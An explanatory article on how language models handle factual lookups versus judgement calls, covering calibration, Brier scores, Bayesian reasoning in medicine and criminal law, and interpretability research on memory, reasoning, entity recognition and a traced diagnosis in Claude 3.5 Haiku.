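# Whether language models distinguish factual lookup from judgement calls

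## What separates a lookup from a judgement call

Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people ask these assistants very different questions. One person asks for the normal range of potassium in the blood. Another uploads a chest X-ray and asks what it shows. Someone following a murder case asks whom prosecutors have charged, and then asks who did it.

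The questions about potassium and about the charge are *lookups*, requests with answers already on record that anyone can check against a source. Laboratories print the potassium range (roughly 3.5 to 5 millimoles per litre in adults, with small differences between laboratories), and courts keep lists of charges. The questions about the X-ray and about who did it are *judgement calls*, requests for a conclusion about a particular case when the available evidence leaves more than one answer open. A conclusion such as "pneumonia" or "the brother" is a *verdict*, a term used here more broadly than for a jury's decision.

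Judgement calls can have true answers, just as lookups do. Somebody killed the victim, and the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. The same issue arises when people apply probability to trials, where the disputed events are already over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), most of them treat probability as a degree of belief based on the evidence, so a claim about the past can deserve 60% even though the event either happened or didn't. A request is a judgement call when the evidence in hand doesn't establish the fact, and it can become a lookup when more evidence arrives. For example, identifying a lump becomes a lookup once a biopsy report is in the file.

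It is easy to give one sort of answer in place of the other, especially in criminal cases. The Crown Prosecution Service states in *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*, the rules prosecutors in England and Wales use to decide on charges, that its assessment of a case does not imply guilt and that only a court can find guilt. The name on the charge sheet therefore answers "whom have they charged?" but not "who did it?", even if that person later turns out to have done it.

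A language model answers all four questions by the same procedure. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces both the figure "3.5" and the word "pneumonia" this way. An assistant may first run a web search and attach a link, which helps with a lookup, but it still composes the sentence token by token, and the form of the sentence doesn't show whether it is a record or a verdict. Wording is a poor guide too. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* that models tend to phrase falsehoods as confidently as truths.

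### Two kinds of uncertainty

Showing users the token probabilities would not reliably warn them of errors, because a low probability can mean either that the model lacks knowledge or that several words would fit. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about Sweden. Suppose a model writes that Vänern is the largest lake in Finland, having put only 5% on the word "Finland". The low probability is a useful warning here, because the lake is in Sweden and a better-informed model would have known that. Now suppose the model writes that Sweden has beautiful lakes, with 5% on the word "lakes". This sentence has no error, and the other 95% may be spread over "landscapes", "cities" and "people", which fit just as well.

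Doubt of the "Finland" sort is *model uncertainty* (epistemic uncertainty in the technical literature), which comes from what the model does not know or cannot do, though a definite answer exists. Doubt of the "lakes" sort is *data uncertainty* (aleatoric uncertainty), which arises when the question or the evidence does not settle the answer for anyone. Training larger models on more text reduces model uncertainty but not data uncertainty. If two diseases look the same on a chest X-ray, a model cannot tell them apart from that image, however much it has learned about chest X-rays. It needs new information about the patient, perhaps from a blood test or a second image.

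Many words can correctly complete the "lakes" sentence about Sweden, but only one account of the patient's lung is true, and the X-ray doesn't show which. Both count as data uncertainty because a perfectly informed reader of the same material would still be uncertain.

Lookups usually fail because of model uncertainty. A judgement call involves data uncertainty by definition, and very often model uncertainty too, since the model may, for example, read an X-ray worse than a radiologist would. Someone who lacks a fact should find it, while someone whose evidence is thin should get more evidence or say which answers remain open. A single low probability does not show which response is needed. Researchers have tested whether models can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

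### Calibration and the Brier score

A verdict on an open case can be reasonable and still turn out false, so marking individual answers right or wrong is weak evidence of whether the model's confidence was justified. Researchers usually look at many answers together to test *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. If a well-calibrated model puts 30% on option A in a long series of multiple-choice questions, option A should be correct in about 30% of them. Studies that Ahdritz and colleagues cite found that models were well calibrated, at least before fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. That limit matters because the public mostly uses fine-tuned models.

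To put a number on a single forecast, statisticians use the Brier score:

(p − y)²

The score is (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better. Suppose two models diagnose pneumonia from the same X-ray, but the patient doesn't have it. The model that gave pneumonia a 95% probability scores (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. The model that gave it 60% scores (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36, so the more confident model's score is about two and a half times as high.

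Over many cases, a model can't gain by overstating its confidence, even though a confident answer scores better when it is right. Suppose that 70% of films of this kind turn out to be pneumonia. The last column below gives the average score for each stated probability.

| Stated probability | Score if pneumonia | Score if not | Average when 70% are pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
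| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast of 70% scores best, which is why this measure suits judgement calls better than a count of right answers, which rewards guessing. But even the honest forecaster scores 0.21. If the film really does not settle the matter, that 0.21 comes from the limits of the evidence, and no model can score lower without more information. If a better reader could have told the cases apart, part of the 0.21 was model uncertainty.

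A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If thirty of a hundred patients have a disease and a model gives every patient a 30% chance of having it, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a doctor work out which thirty to treat.

### From evidence to a probability

That imaginary model reported only the *base rate*, meaning how common a condition or event is before anyone considers the evidence of the case. A verdict has to start from the base rate and then move away from it as far as the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move, and its simplest form uses odds (a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4):

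posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds come from the base rate, or from whatever else one knew beforehand. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. The posterior odds are the odds one should assign after seeing the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case in which a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and an expert testifies that an unrelated person would match by coincidence 5% of the time. The probability that the defendant is the source also depends on how likely that was before the blood test. If it was 1%, the prior odds were 1 to 99. A true source would almost certainly match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The posterior odds are then 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, rather than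 the 95% that the expert's figure might suggest.

Lawyers call the leap to 95% the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance of a match given innocence with the chance of innocence given a match. The 95% would be correct only if the defendant had been as likely as not to be the source before anyone tested the blood. If he were one of 10,000 people in a town, with nothing else against him, the same match would make the chance that he was the source about 1 in 500. The expert's 5% is the same in all three calculations, and anyone could look it up in the transcript, but the verdict depends on how likely he was to be the source before the test.

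The English trial of Sally Clark shows how badly this can go. Two of her infant sons died, in 1996 and 1998. A paediatrician, Roy Meadow, testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543, and squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring assumes that the deaths were independent, but genes or surroundings shared by brothers could make a second death more likely. Also, both murder and natural causes would account for two dead babies, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the deaths alone do not shift the odds between the two explanations. The jury needed to compare how rare two natural deaths are with how rare two murders are, and the 1 in 73 million figure covers only the natural deaths. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

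### Why 30% can be enough for a scan and too little for a charge

A probability is not yet a verdict. Somebody still has to decide whether 17%, or 30%, or 90% is enough, and enough for what. The *decision threshold* is the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the costs of the two possible errors. Acting when there was nothing there is a false alarm. Failing to act when there was something is a miss. If p is the probability that there is something there, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and holding back has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. The two are equal at

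p* = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

and above p* it is better to act.

*Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline for clinicians from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), last updated in April 2026, uses a 3% risk of cancer as its threshold for urgent referrals and for urgent investigations such as brain scans and endoscopies. A patient whose symptoms carry a 30% chance of cancer is well above it. The group that developed the guideline chose 3% after weighing the financial and clinical costs of sending more people for tests. Few of the recommendations in the previous guideline had gone below 5%. NICE allows exceptions, including for children, where the recommendations go below 3% without a fixed figure.

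Under the formula, a 3% threshold amounts to treating a missed cancer as about 32 times as bad as a needless referral (97 ÷ 3). That ratio is inferred from the threshold; the guideline group did not give it. If a needless scan counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed cancer as 32, then at a 30% chance of cancer the expected harm is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from scanning and 0.3 × 32 = 9.6 from not scanning, so scanning is clearly better.

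Now take a suspect who, on all the evidence, is 30% likely to have committed a murder. Suppose a false accusation is nine times as bad as leaving a guilty person unaccused. The threshold for accusing is then 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 90%. Accusing this suspect has an expected harm of 0.7 × 9 = 6.3, against 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for holding back, so the same 30% is now too low to justify accusing. Someone might think nine is too high, but 30% would be enough only if leaving a guilty person unaccused were more than twice as bad as a false accusation.

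Actual prosecutors do not work with such ratios. Under the test that the Crown Prosecution Service normally applies, they may charge only if a court, properly directed, is more likely than not to convict, and the court may convict only if it is sure. A 30% chance of guilt falls well short of both standards. (In limited circumstances, where there are substantial grounds to object to bail, prosecutors can charge on reasonable suspicion if the case meets five conditions.) Prosecutors must also stop a weak case however serious the crime, whereas in the formula a more serious crime makes a miss worse and so lowers the threshold.

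How probable a claim must be before someone acts on it depends more on the action than on whether the field is medicine or law. A 30% chance of cancer justifies a scan but not removing a lung, and a 30% chance that a suspect is guilty justifies checking his alibi. A model that replies "this is cancer" or "he did it" doesn't account for which action its answer will support.

Even a very high probability may not be enough for a court. Philosophers have long debated cases that rest on what they call naked statistical evidence. In one example, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and prosecutors pick one of the hundred at random. He is 99% likely to be guilty, yet convicting him on that figure alone strikes most people as wrong, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these cases as a key challenge to the probabilistic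 approach to trials. Clearing the probability threshold is therefore at best a necessary condition for a legal verdict.

### Requests that are partly both

Many requests are hard to classify as either a lookup or a judgement call. Diagnosing a small child from a written case that describes a barking cough, a hoarse voice and noisy breathing at night looks like a judgement call. But these are the textbook signs of croup, and a model whose training text described them together many times can recall the diagnosis. A high score on cases like this is little evidence of how the model would do with a child whose signs fit two different diagnoses.

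In other fields too, a model that appears to be assessing something may be recalling it. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had models rate news websites as reliable or unreliable and compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets against set criteria. Given the text of the homepage, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong flags and missed ones). Given only the web address, it still reached 0.78. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini dropped from 0.79 to 0.77. Much of what looked like a verdict on a page could have been memory of the outlet's reputation, and Loru and colleagues conclude that the two become hard to disentangle. Both models are well behind the current ones, but the same check, removing the evidence and seeing whether the verdict changes, would work on any model.

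Some lookups involve a lot of uncertainty. The name of the man who chaired a village council in 1931 may be in a county archive but not in a model's training text. The model may still produce a plausible surname. The uncertainty comes entirely from the model's lack of information, because the archive record settles the question.

Choosing a drug dose for a particular patient takes both lookup and judgement. The standard dose per kilogram of an antibiotic such as gentamicin is on record, but whether a patient should have that dose depends on how well her kidneys work, what else she takes and how ill she is, and some of this may be unknown. A model can misremember the standard dose or recommend it for a patient it doesn't suit, and checking a reference book will catch only the first error. Similarly, the 3% figure in the cancer guideline can be looked up, but NICE does not make its recommendations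 mandatory and expects clinicians to weigh them alongside each patient's needs, preferences and values. It is therefore often more useful to classify each part of a request than the request as a whole.

### A difference of kind or of degree

On the account so far, a verdict is a probability compared with a threshold, so anything that can estimate probabilities can make judgement calls, well or badly. On this view, a model differs from a good doctor by degree, in how well it uses base rates and how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. The way to find out how much they differ is to measure both.

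Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, separates two kinds of intelligence in his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, which shares its argument with his 2019 book on the promise of AI. *Reckoning* is the calculative rationality at which computers excel. *Judgment* is dispassionate, deliberative thought, fitted to the situation and grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith expects reckoning systems to change the world, but he thinks nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to a system capable of judgment. He holds that a system to which nothing matters has not judged, however often it is right, so a better Brier score would not answer his objection.

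Loru and colleagues provide data on a related claim. They compared expert ratings of 2,286 news sites with those of six models, including DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and the two named above. The models agreed with the rating service NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of them. The call is hardest on sites to which a second rating service gave medium credibility. These two models labelled roughly three quarters of those sites unreliable, while Gemini split them more evenly. Loru and colleagues infer from the keywords the models gave as reasons that models may rely on word associations and statistical regularities where people reason about context. They call the resulting danger *epistemia*, an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification.

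The inference is weaker than the measurements. The keywords a model gives as its reasons are themselves output, so they are only indirect evidence of how it reached the rating. And if relying on surface cues disqualifies a verdict from being a judgement, many human verdicts are disqualified too. Fifty non-expert Italian volunteers followed the same steps as a set of Gemini agents, and on the 27 sites that both groups rated, the volunteers' ratings showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. The volunteers relied on tone and writing quality, while the agents gave more weight to who owned the site, which is closer to what professional fact-checkers do.

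Walter Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote that study, went further with other colleagues in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that the process by which a model generates text is "not itself a form of judgment", and list seven ways it differs from human judgment: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. They hold that epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and well calibrated. A blunter version of the argument appeared in Scientific American: a model cannot form or revise beliefs, and can tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one only by analogy to earlier patterns of language. That last claim is partly empirical, and experiments on what models represent internally can help test it.

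In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning from Quattrociocchi and his colleagues but dispute the comparison behind it. They argue that it sets a person with a body, colleagues, institutions and records against a model in isolation, so much of the difference was built into the comparison. People also mistake correlation for cause, express badly calibrated confidence and fail to suspend judgement when they should. When human verdicts are reliable, it is largely because of written records, replication, adversarial review and procedures that expose error. Telescopes and databases are indispensable within practices that check them, even though telescopes do not perceive and databases do not remember. Cabitza and Colombo hold that models lack understanding and responsibility, and they do not conclude that models judge. They propose assessing the whole practice in which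 people prompt a model and check and use its text.

Much of this disagreement is about what "judgement" means. If it means reaching well-calibrated conclusions from incomplete evidence, experiments can show how close a given model comes, though the result may differ for the next model. If it includes answering for the conclusion, calibration results can't settle the question. The objection from responsibility also raises a practical question, even for those who think the difference is one of degree, about who chooses the costs in the formula for p*. A model can supply the probability. In the cancer guideline, a group of people weighed the costs and published the result, and for criminal charges the threshold comes from a code that the Director of Public Prosecutions issues under an Act of Parliament. A chat assistant that gives a bare verdict also applies some threshold, but usually nobody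 has said whose it is.

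## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact and when it works out an answer

A model produces "3.5" and "pneumonia" by the same token-by-token procedure, but the calculations behind them could still differ. The model passes a question through many layers of arithmetic before it produces the first word of an answer, and researchers can record the numbers at every layer. If those numbers differed between lookups and judgement calls, a developer could use them to attach a warning to the judgement calls. Most research so far has looked for a related but different distinction, between questions a model answers from memory and questions it has to work out.

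### Hidden states and how to compare them

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the list has 1,024 numbers and goes through 28 layers. Each layer adds two things to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes what has accumulated at that position:

h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + m(l)

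Here h(l) is the list after layer l, a(l) is what the attention heads add and m(l) is what the feed-forward network adds. Researchers call h(l) a *hidden state*. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state after the last layer. Studies of how a model handles a question usually look at the hidden state on the question's last token, because there the attention heads can draw on the whole question and the model is about to start its answer.

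Nobody can read a meaning off 1,024 numbers by eye. A simple way to look for a pattern is the difference-in-means method. Researchers run two groups of questions through the model and record the hidden state at the same layer and position each time. They average the hidden states within each group, then subtract one average from the other:

r = (average h over reasoning questions) − (average h over memory questions)

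The result, r, is also a list of 1,024 numbers. Researchers call it a *direction* because it points from the centre of the memory group to the centre of the reasoning group. To score a new question, they scale r to length 1 (written r̂), multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the question's hidden state, and add up the products.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the reasoning questions averaged (4, 2) while the memory questions averaged (1, −2). The difference between these averages is r = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The reasoning average then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4, and the memory average scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1. A new question with the hidden state (2, 1) scores 2, slightly above the halfway point of 1.5, so it falls on the reasoning side.

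The method will produce a direction for almost any two groups of questions, such as long and short ones, or ones about cats and dogs, so finding a direction means very little. How well the direction sorts questions that weren't used to calculate it matters more, as does what else differs between the groups.

### A direction between memory and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to four families of open models: LLaMA3-8B, Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo2-7B. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score every question in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, from 0 (pure memory) to 1 (pure reasoning), and split the questions at 0.5 into a memory group and a reasoning group. They added school maths problems in several languages to the reasoning group, and short factual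 questions and the humanities part of a Chinese exam to the memory group.

In the middle layers of all four models, a straight line separated the two groups well. The same direction worked for multiple-choice and open questions, and for English and Chinese. In three of the four families, the pattern was much the same before and after fine-tuning, which suggests it comes from the initial training on text.

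A hidden state's score along this direction tended to rise gradually with GPT-4o's reasoning rating for the question. The Spearman correlation was 0.840 in the base version of LLaMA3-8B and 0.752 in the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.3, where 1 would mean that the two rankings had the same order. Some of this correlation was inevitable, because the same ratings had been used to sort the MMLU-Pro questions into groups. But the sorting used only whether a rating was above or below 0.5, so it doesn't explain a steady rise within each group. Programming tasks scored near the boundary, as expected if writing code requires both remembering commands and working out a procedure.

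Hong and colleagues then tested whether the direction affects answers, by *steering*, which means changing the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + α × r

A positive α pushes the hidden state towards the reasoning group, and a negative α pushes it towards the memory group. Reasoning questions were given a positive α and memory questions a negative one, with the size tuned on separate questions. This raised the base version of Gemma2-9B from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the memory half. Most gains were far smaller. The same model went from 61.9% to 63.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and Mistral stayed at 12.0% on the multilingual version of GSM8K.

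Hong and colleagues give the example of a question about sound waves in air: if a wave with frequency f travels at speed v, how fast does a wave with frequency 4f travel? The speed doesn't depend on the frequency, so the answer is v. GPT-4o had classified this as a memory question, but LLaMA3-8B's hidden state was on the reasoning side, and the model worked through a few lines of incorrect algebra to reach v/4. When the researchers shifted the hidden state towards the memory side, the model answered v. They collected 184 wrong answers with this kind of mismatch, and shifting the hidden state towards the side that matched the question's label fixed 21% of them.

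The researchers used each question's existing label to choose which way to push the model. The gains are therefore evidence that the direction influences answers, but they don't show that a model uses the right approach without being pushed. The 184 mismatches suggest that it sometimes doesn't.

Another test is relevant to the croup case, where the model may remember the diagnosis instead of working it out. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers and other details in problems from GSM8K, so memorised answers no longer help. Pushing the models away from reasoning lowered their scores more on these altered problems than on the originals, and a very slight push even raised the original scores a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that GSM8K was in the models' training data and that they partly remembered it. If so, a model can answer a question from memory even when the question seems to need reasoning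 and a dataset labels it that way.

All four models are small by current standards, and the questions had short answers. Hong and colleagues leave open whether the direction matters when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, as many assistants now do.

### What a word count can do without a language model

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, looked for the same split in Qwen3-0.6B and checked what else might explain it. The first attempt compared competition maths problems with trivia, but the maths problems were so much longer that a classifier using only question length sorted about 96.5% of the questions correctly. Nabi then took 200 questions from two maths sets and 200 from two trivia sets, with similar lengths in both groups.

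The table gives the results on questions not used for fitting. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen reasoning question scores higher than a randomly chosen recall question, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, with the labels shuffled | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Length of the question | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Word frequencies in the question | 0.96 | 0.99 |
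| One direction in the hidden states | 0.9975 | 1.00 |

A classifier using all 1,024 numbers did no better than the single direction, so one direction was enough to separate these questions. But the word-frequency classifier, which uses no language model and only counts words, giving more weight to distinctive ones, got about 384 of the 400 right, compared with about 399 for the hidden states. Maths problems and trivia use such different vocabulary that word counts are nearly enough to tell them apart.

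The direction still separates the groups of questions after this control, but the control weakens the usual interpretation that the direction represents reasoning. A direction that represented only "this is a maths problem" would pass Nabi's test just as easily. The hidden states did better than word counts on about 15 questions, which may be because they capture something deeper than vocabulary, or only because they capture topic better than word counts do. Nabi therefore claims only that the direction separates these particular groups of questions, not that it is a general marker of reasoning.

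The same objection is weaker against the earlier result. That direction works on both English and Chinese problems, which vocabulary alone can't explain, because word counts learned from English would be useless on Chinese. Topic might explain it, since a model can represent a subject in much the same way in both languages. However, Hong and colleagues report that physics and history questions fall on the same side when both need a lot of reasoning. This is the best evidence that their direction tracks more than subject, but another language model rated how much reasoning the questions needed, and it may have relied on cues such as numbers or a long scenario.

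Nabi also tested whether the direction survives further training, comparing the base model with a public version that someone else had trained on school maths. That version was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. When Nabi recalculated the direction for the retrained model, it again separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but it had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are at right angles, averaged about 0.45 across the layers and fell to 0.17 around layer 15.

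Nabi compared only two versions of one very small model, and much else in the hidden states had also changed, so the change may not be specific to this direction. Even so, a developer who used such a direction to trigger warnings would have to check it, and probably recalculate it, after each round of training.

### Disabling one ability at a time

Two groups of questions can produce different hidden states even if the model uses the same parts to answer both. To find out whether it does, researchers disable parts of the model and see which answers get worse, a method called *ablation*. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, with 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. The reasoning set included puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad, and a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers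 to these. In one, the solver sees sentences in Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and has to infer enough grammar to translate new sentences.

Researchers identified which layers, attention heads and neurons were more active on recall questions and which were more active on reasoning questions, then disabled each group separately. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Disabling an equal number of components at random lowered both by 2%.

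One would expect this pattern from partly separate machinery, but the evidence is weak. With 30 questions of each kind, a 15% drop is four or five answers at most. In their abstract, Fartale and colleagues claim the pattern for the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but they describe experiments only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and list LLaMA and Mistral under future work. They also conclude that early and middle layers support recall while deeper layers support reasoning, but in their own cross-checked list the reasoning layers are 1, 2 and 18 out of 28, and the recall layers include 19 and 25.

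Some of the reasoning questions are also weak. One includes the statements that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, and the model has to name the continent Paris is in. The answer is already in the question, so a model could copy it without reasoning.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reviews research that points to a more general problem with ablation, which is that a model may have spare routes to the same answer. In GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, disabling an attention head that copies a name into the answer can cause backup heads in later layers to take over. Another study searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a given task alone, and found several sets with little overlap. If a model has spare routes, a small drop in performance after ablation doesn't show that the disabled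 part mattered little, and a large drop doesn't show that it was the only part involved.

### Recognising a name

A model asked to look up a fact may or may not have it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of whether a model has a fact in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for recorded details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

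Ferrando and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Many of these directions match a single recognisable concept, and researchers call them *features*. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One of the unknown-name features was active on the made-up player Wilson Brown, the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film *20 Angry Men*. Both kinds of feature were clearest in the middle layers.

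They then steered the fine-tuned chat version of the smaller Gemma model. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but for Wilson Brown it turned a refusal into an invented answer. The effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 were in the same direction but weaker.

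The experiments also suggest how this works. Certain attention heads in later layers retrieve details about a name and move them to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made them attend less to the name, even when the model had the facts.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet their features also controlled refusals in the chat assistant fine-tuned from it. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism. But fine-tuning did not make the models' reports of their own knowledge reliable. When asked whether they were sure they knew a name, the models leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

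A second kind of feature comes closer to doubt about the answer itself. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, one feature was more active just before wrong answers than before right ones. On its own it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance, but it would miss many mistakes. In ordinary text, the feature was active on phrases such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" and a patient whose condition police had not disclosed. If the feature reflects uncertainty, it may be mixing data uncertainty, where a writer reports that something is not publicly known, with model uncertainty, where the model is about to get a recorded fact wrong. One feature in one old model isn't enough evidence to tell.

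Name recognition helps with a factual lookup, where the risk is that the model lacks the fact. It helps little with a judgement call such as whether a famous defendant is guilty. The model's training data may include thousands of pages about him, and the "known" feature may be strongly active on his name, while the evidence still leaves his guilt open.

### Tracing a diagnosis step by step

The example closest to a judgement call comes from medicine. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and has since replaced with much stronger ones. Each of the model's neurons responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a stand-in for part of the model, built from 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature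 contributed to later features and to the answer, and drew the result as a network. They then removed the minor links and grouped similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the main steps from question to answer.

In their simplest example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". But the diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, like a memorised pairing. The model also mixed recall and working out when it added 36 and 59. One route used stored associations to put the sum near 92, and another calculated the final digit, 5. Both can evidently contribute to the same token, which fits the finding that many questions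 fall somewhere in the middle of Hong's scale.

In the medical case, as Queloz and Beckmann describe it, the prompt was about a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The prompt ended just before naming the one other symptom to ask about. The model's most likely completion was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (too much protein in the urine).

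Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. In the diagram, the details of the case activated features for preeclampsia, a word that did not appear in the prompt, and these in turn activated features for its other symptoms. The words often appear together in medical text, but if the model had used that as a shortcut, the diagram should have shown direct links from the words of the prompt to the answer. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, a reasonable rival explanation for pain in that part of the body, were active at the same time as those for preeclampsia.

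The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the real model, and its leading suggestion changed to "decreased appetite", a sign of the rival diagnosis. So the preeclampsia features had helped produce the original answer, and without them the rival features could steer it. In this one prompt, the model had something like a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, although an answer of just "preeclampsia" would not have revealed the alternative.

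The experiment did not test whether the strength of such features matches the probability the model assigns to each disease. Testing that would take many cases, some clear and some evenly balanced, to see whether the rival features grow stronger as the evidence for the rival disease does. The question in the prompt, which symptom to check next, also implied that the diagnosis was still open, so the trace can't show whether the model would have registered this without that cue. And high blood pressure late in pregnancy with abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes is close to a textbook case.

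Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The stand-in reproduces the model only approximately, and the diagrams leave out most of what the model does. Suppressing features in the real model helps check whether the stand-in is misleading, but it tests only the links the researchers already suspected. Queloz and Beckmann think a trace like this one can justify trust in the model only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. Finding out how often models diagnose written cases correctly requires separate tests on many patients.

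### Why a signal for reasoning is not a signal for open questions

The distinction between memory and reasoning concerns how a model gets to an answer. The distinction between a lookup and a judgement call concerns whether the evidence settles the answer. The two cut across each other:

| | Mostly memory | Mostly working out |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence settles the answer** | What is the capital of the USA? | What is (5 + 2) × 3? |
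| **Evidence leaves it open** | Who was Jack the Ripper? | Which of two diseases explains these findings? |

A model can answer the Ripper question by repeating a suspect's name from its training text, but the identification is still a judgement call. The model has to work out the arithmetic problem, even though it has one correct answer. The experiments on the reasoning direction and the ablation study both drew almost entirely on the top row, comparing trivia with mathematics and other questions that have an answer key. A direction that perfectly separates recall from reasoning could still be useless for telling judgement calls from questions with a correct answer.

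Researchers have come closer to separating lookup from judgement with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2022 probe that measures model uncertainty by estimating, before the model starts answering, the probability that it knows the answer. Probes from 2023 were trained to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which is closer to measuring data uncertainty. But a judgement call is seldom unanswerable in this sense. An X-ray may make pneumonia twice as likely as the alternative without settling the diagnosis, and the useful response is to say so. A probe that only sorts questions into answerable and unanswerable has no category for that case.

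*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a recent survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), uses two example questions to show that a model can look certain by one measure and uncertain by another. The survey tests Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, another very small model. On a maths question, the model gave the same wrong answer each time it was sampled, so its answers looked certain, but its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many possible wordings, but the sampled answers all took the same side.

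Liang and colleagues use the opinion example to argue for comparing the meanings of answers rather than their wording. The model took the same side every time, although an opinion question may contain nothing that settles it. A method that measures only agreement between answers would therefore record low uncertainty. The same could happen when a model gives a verdict on a suspect or a scan. The survey's two hand-picked questions do not test this, and Liang and colleagues do not present them as a test.

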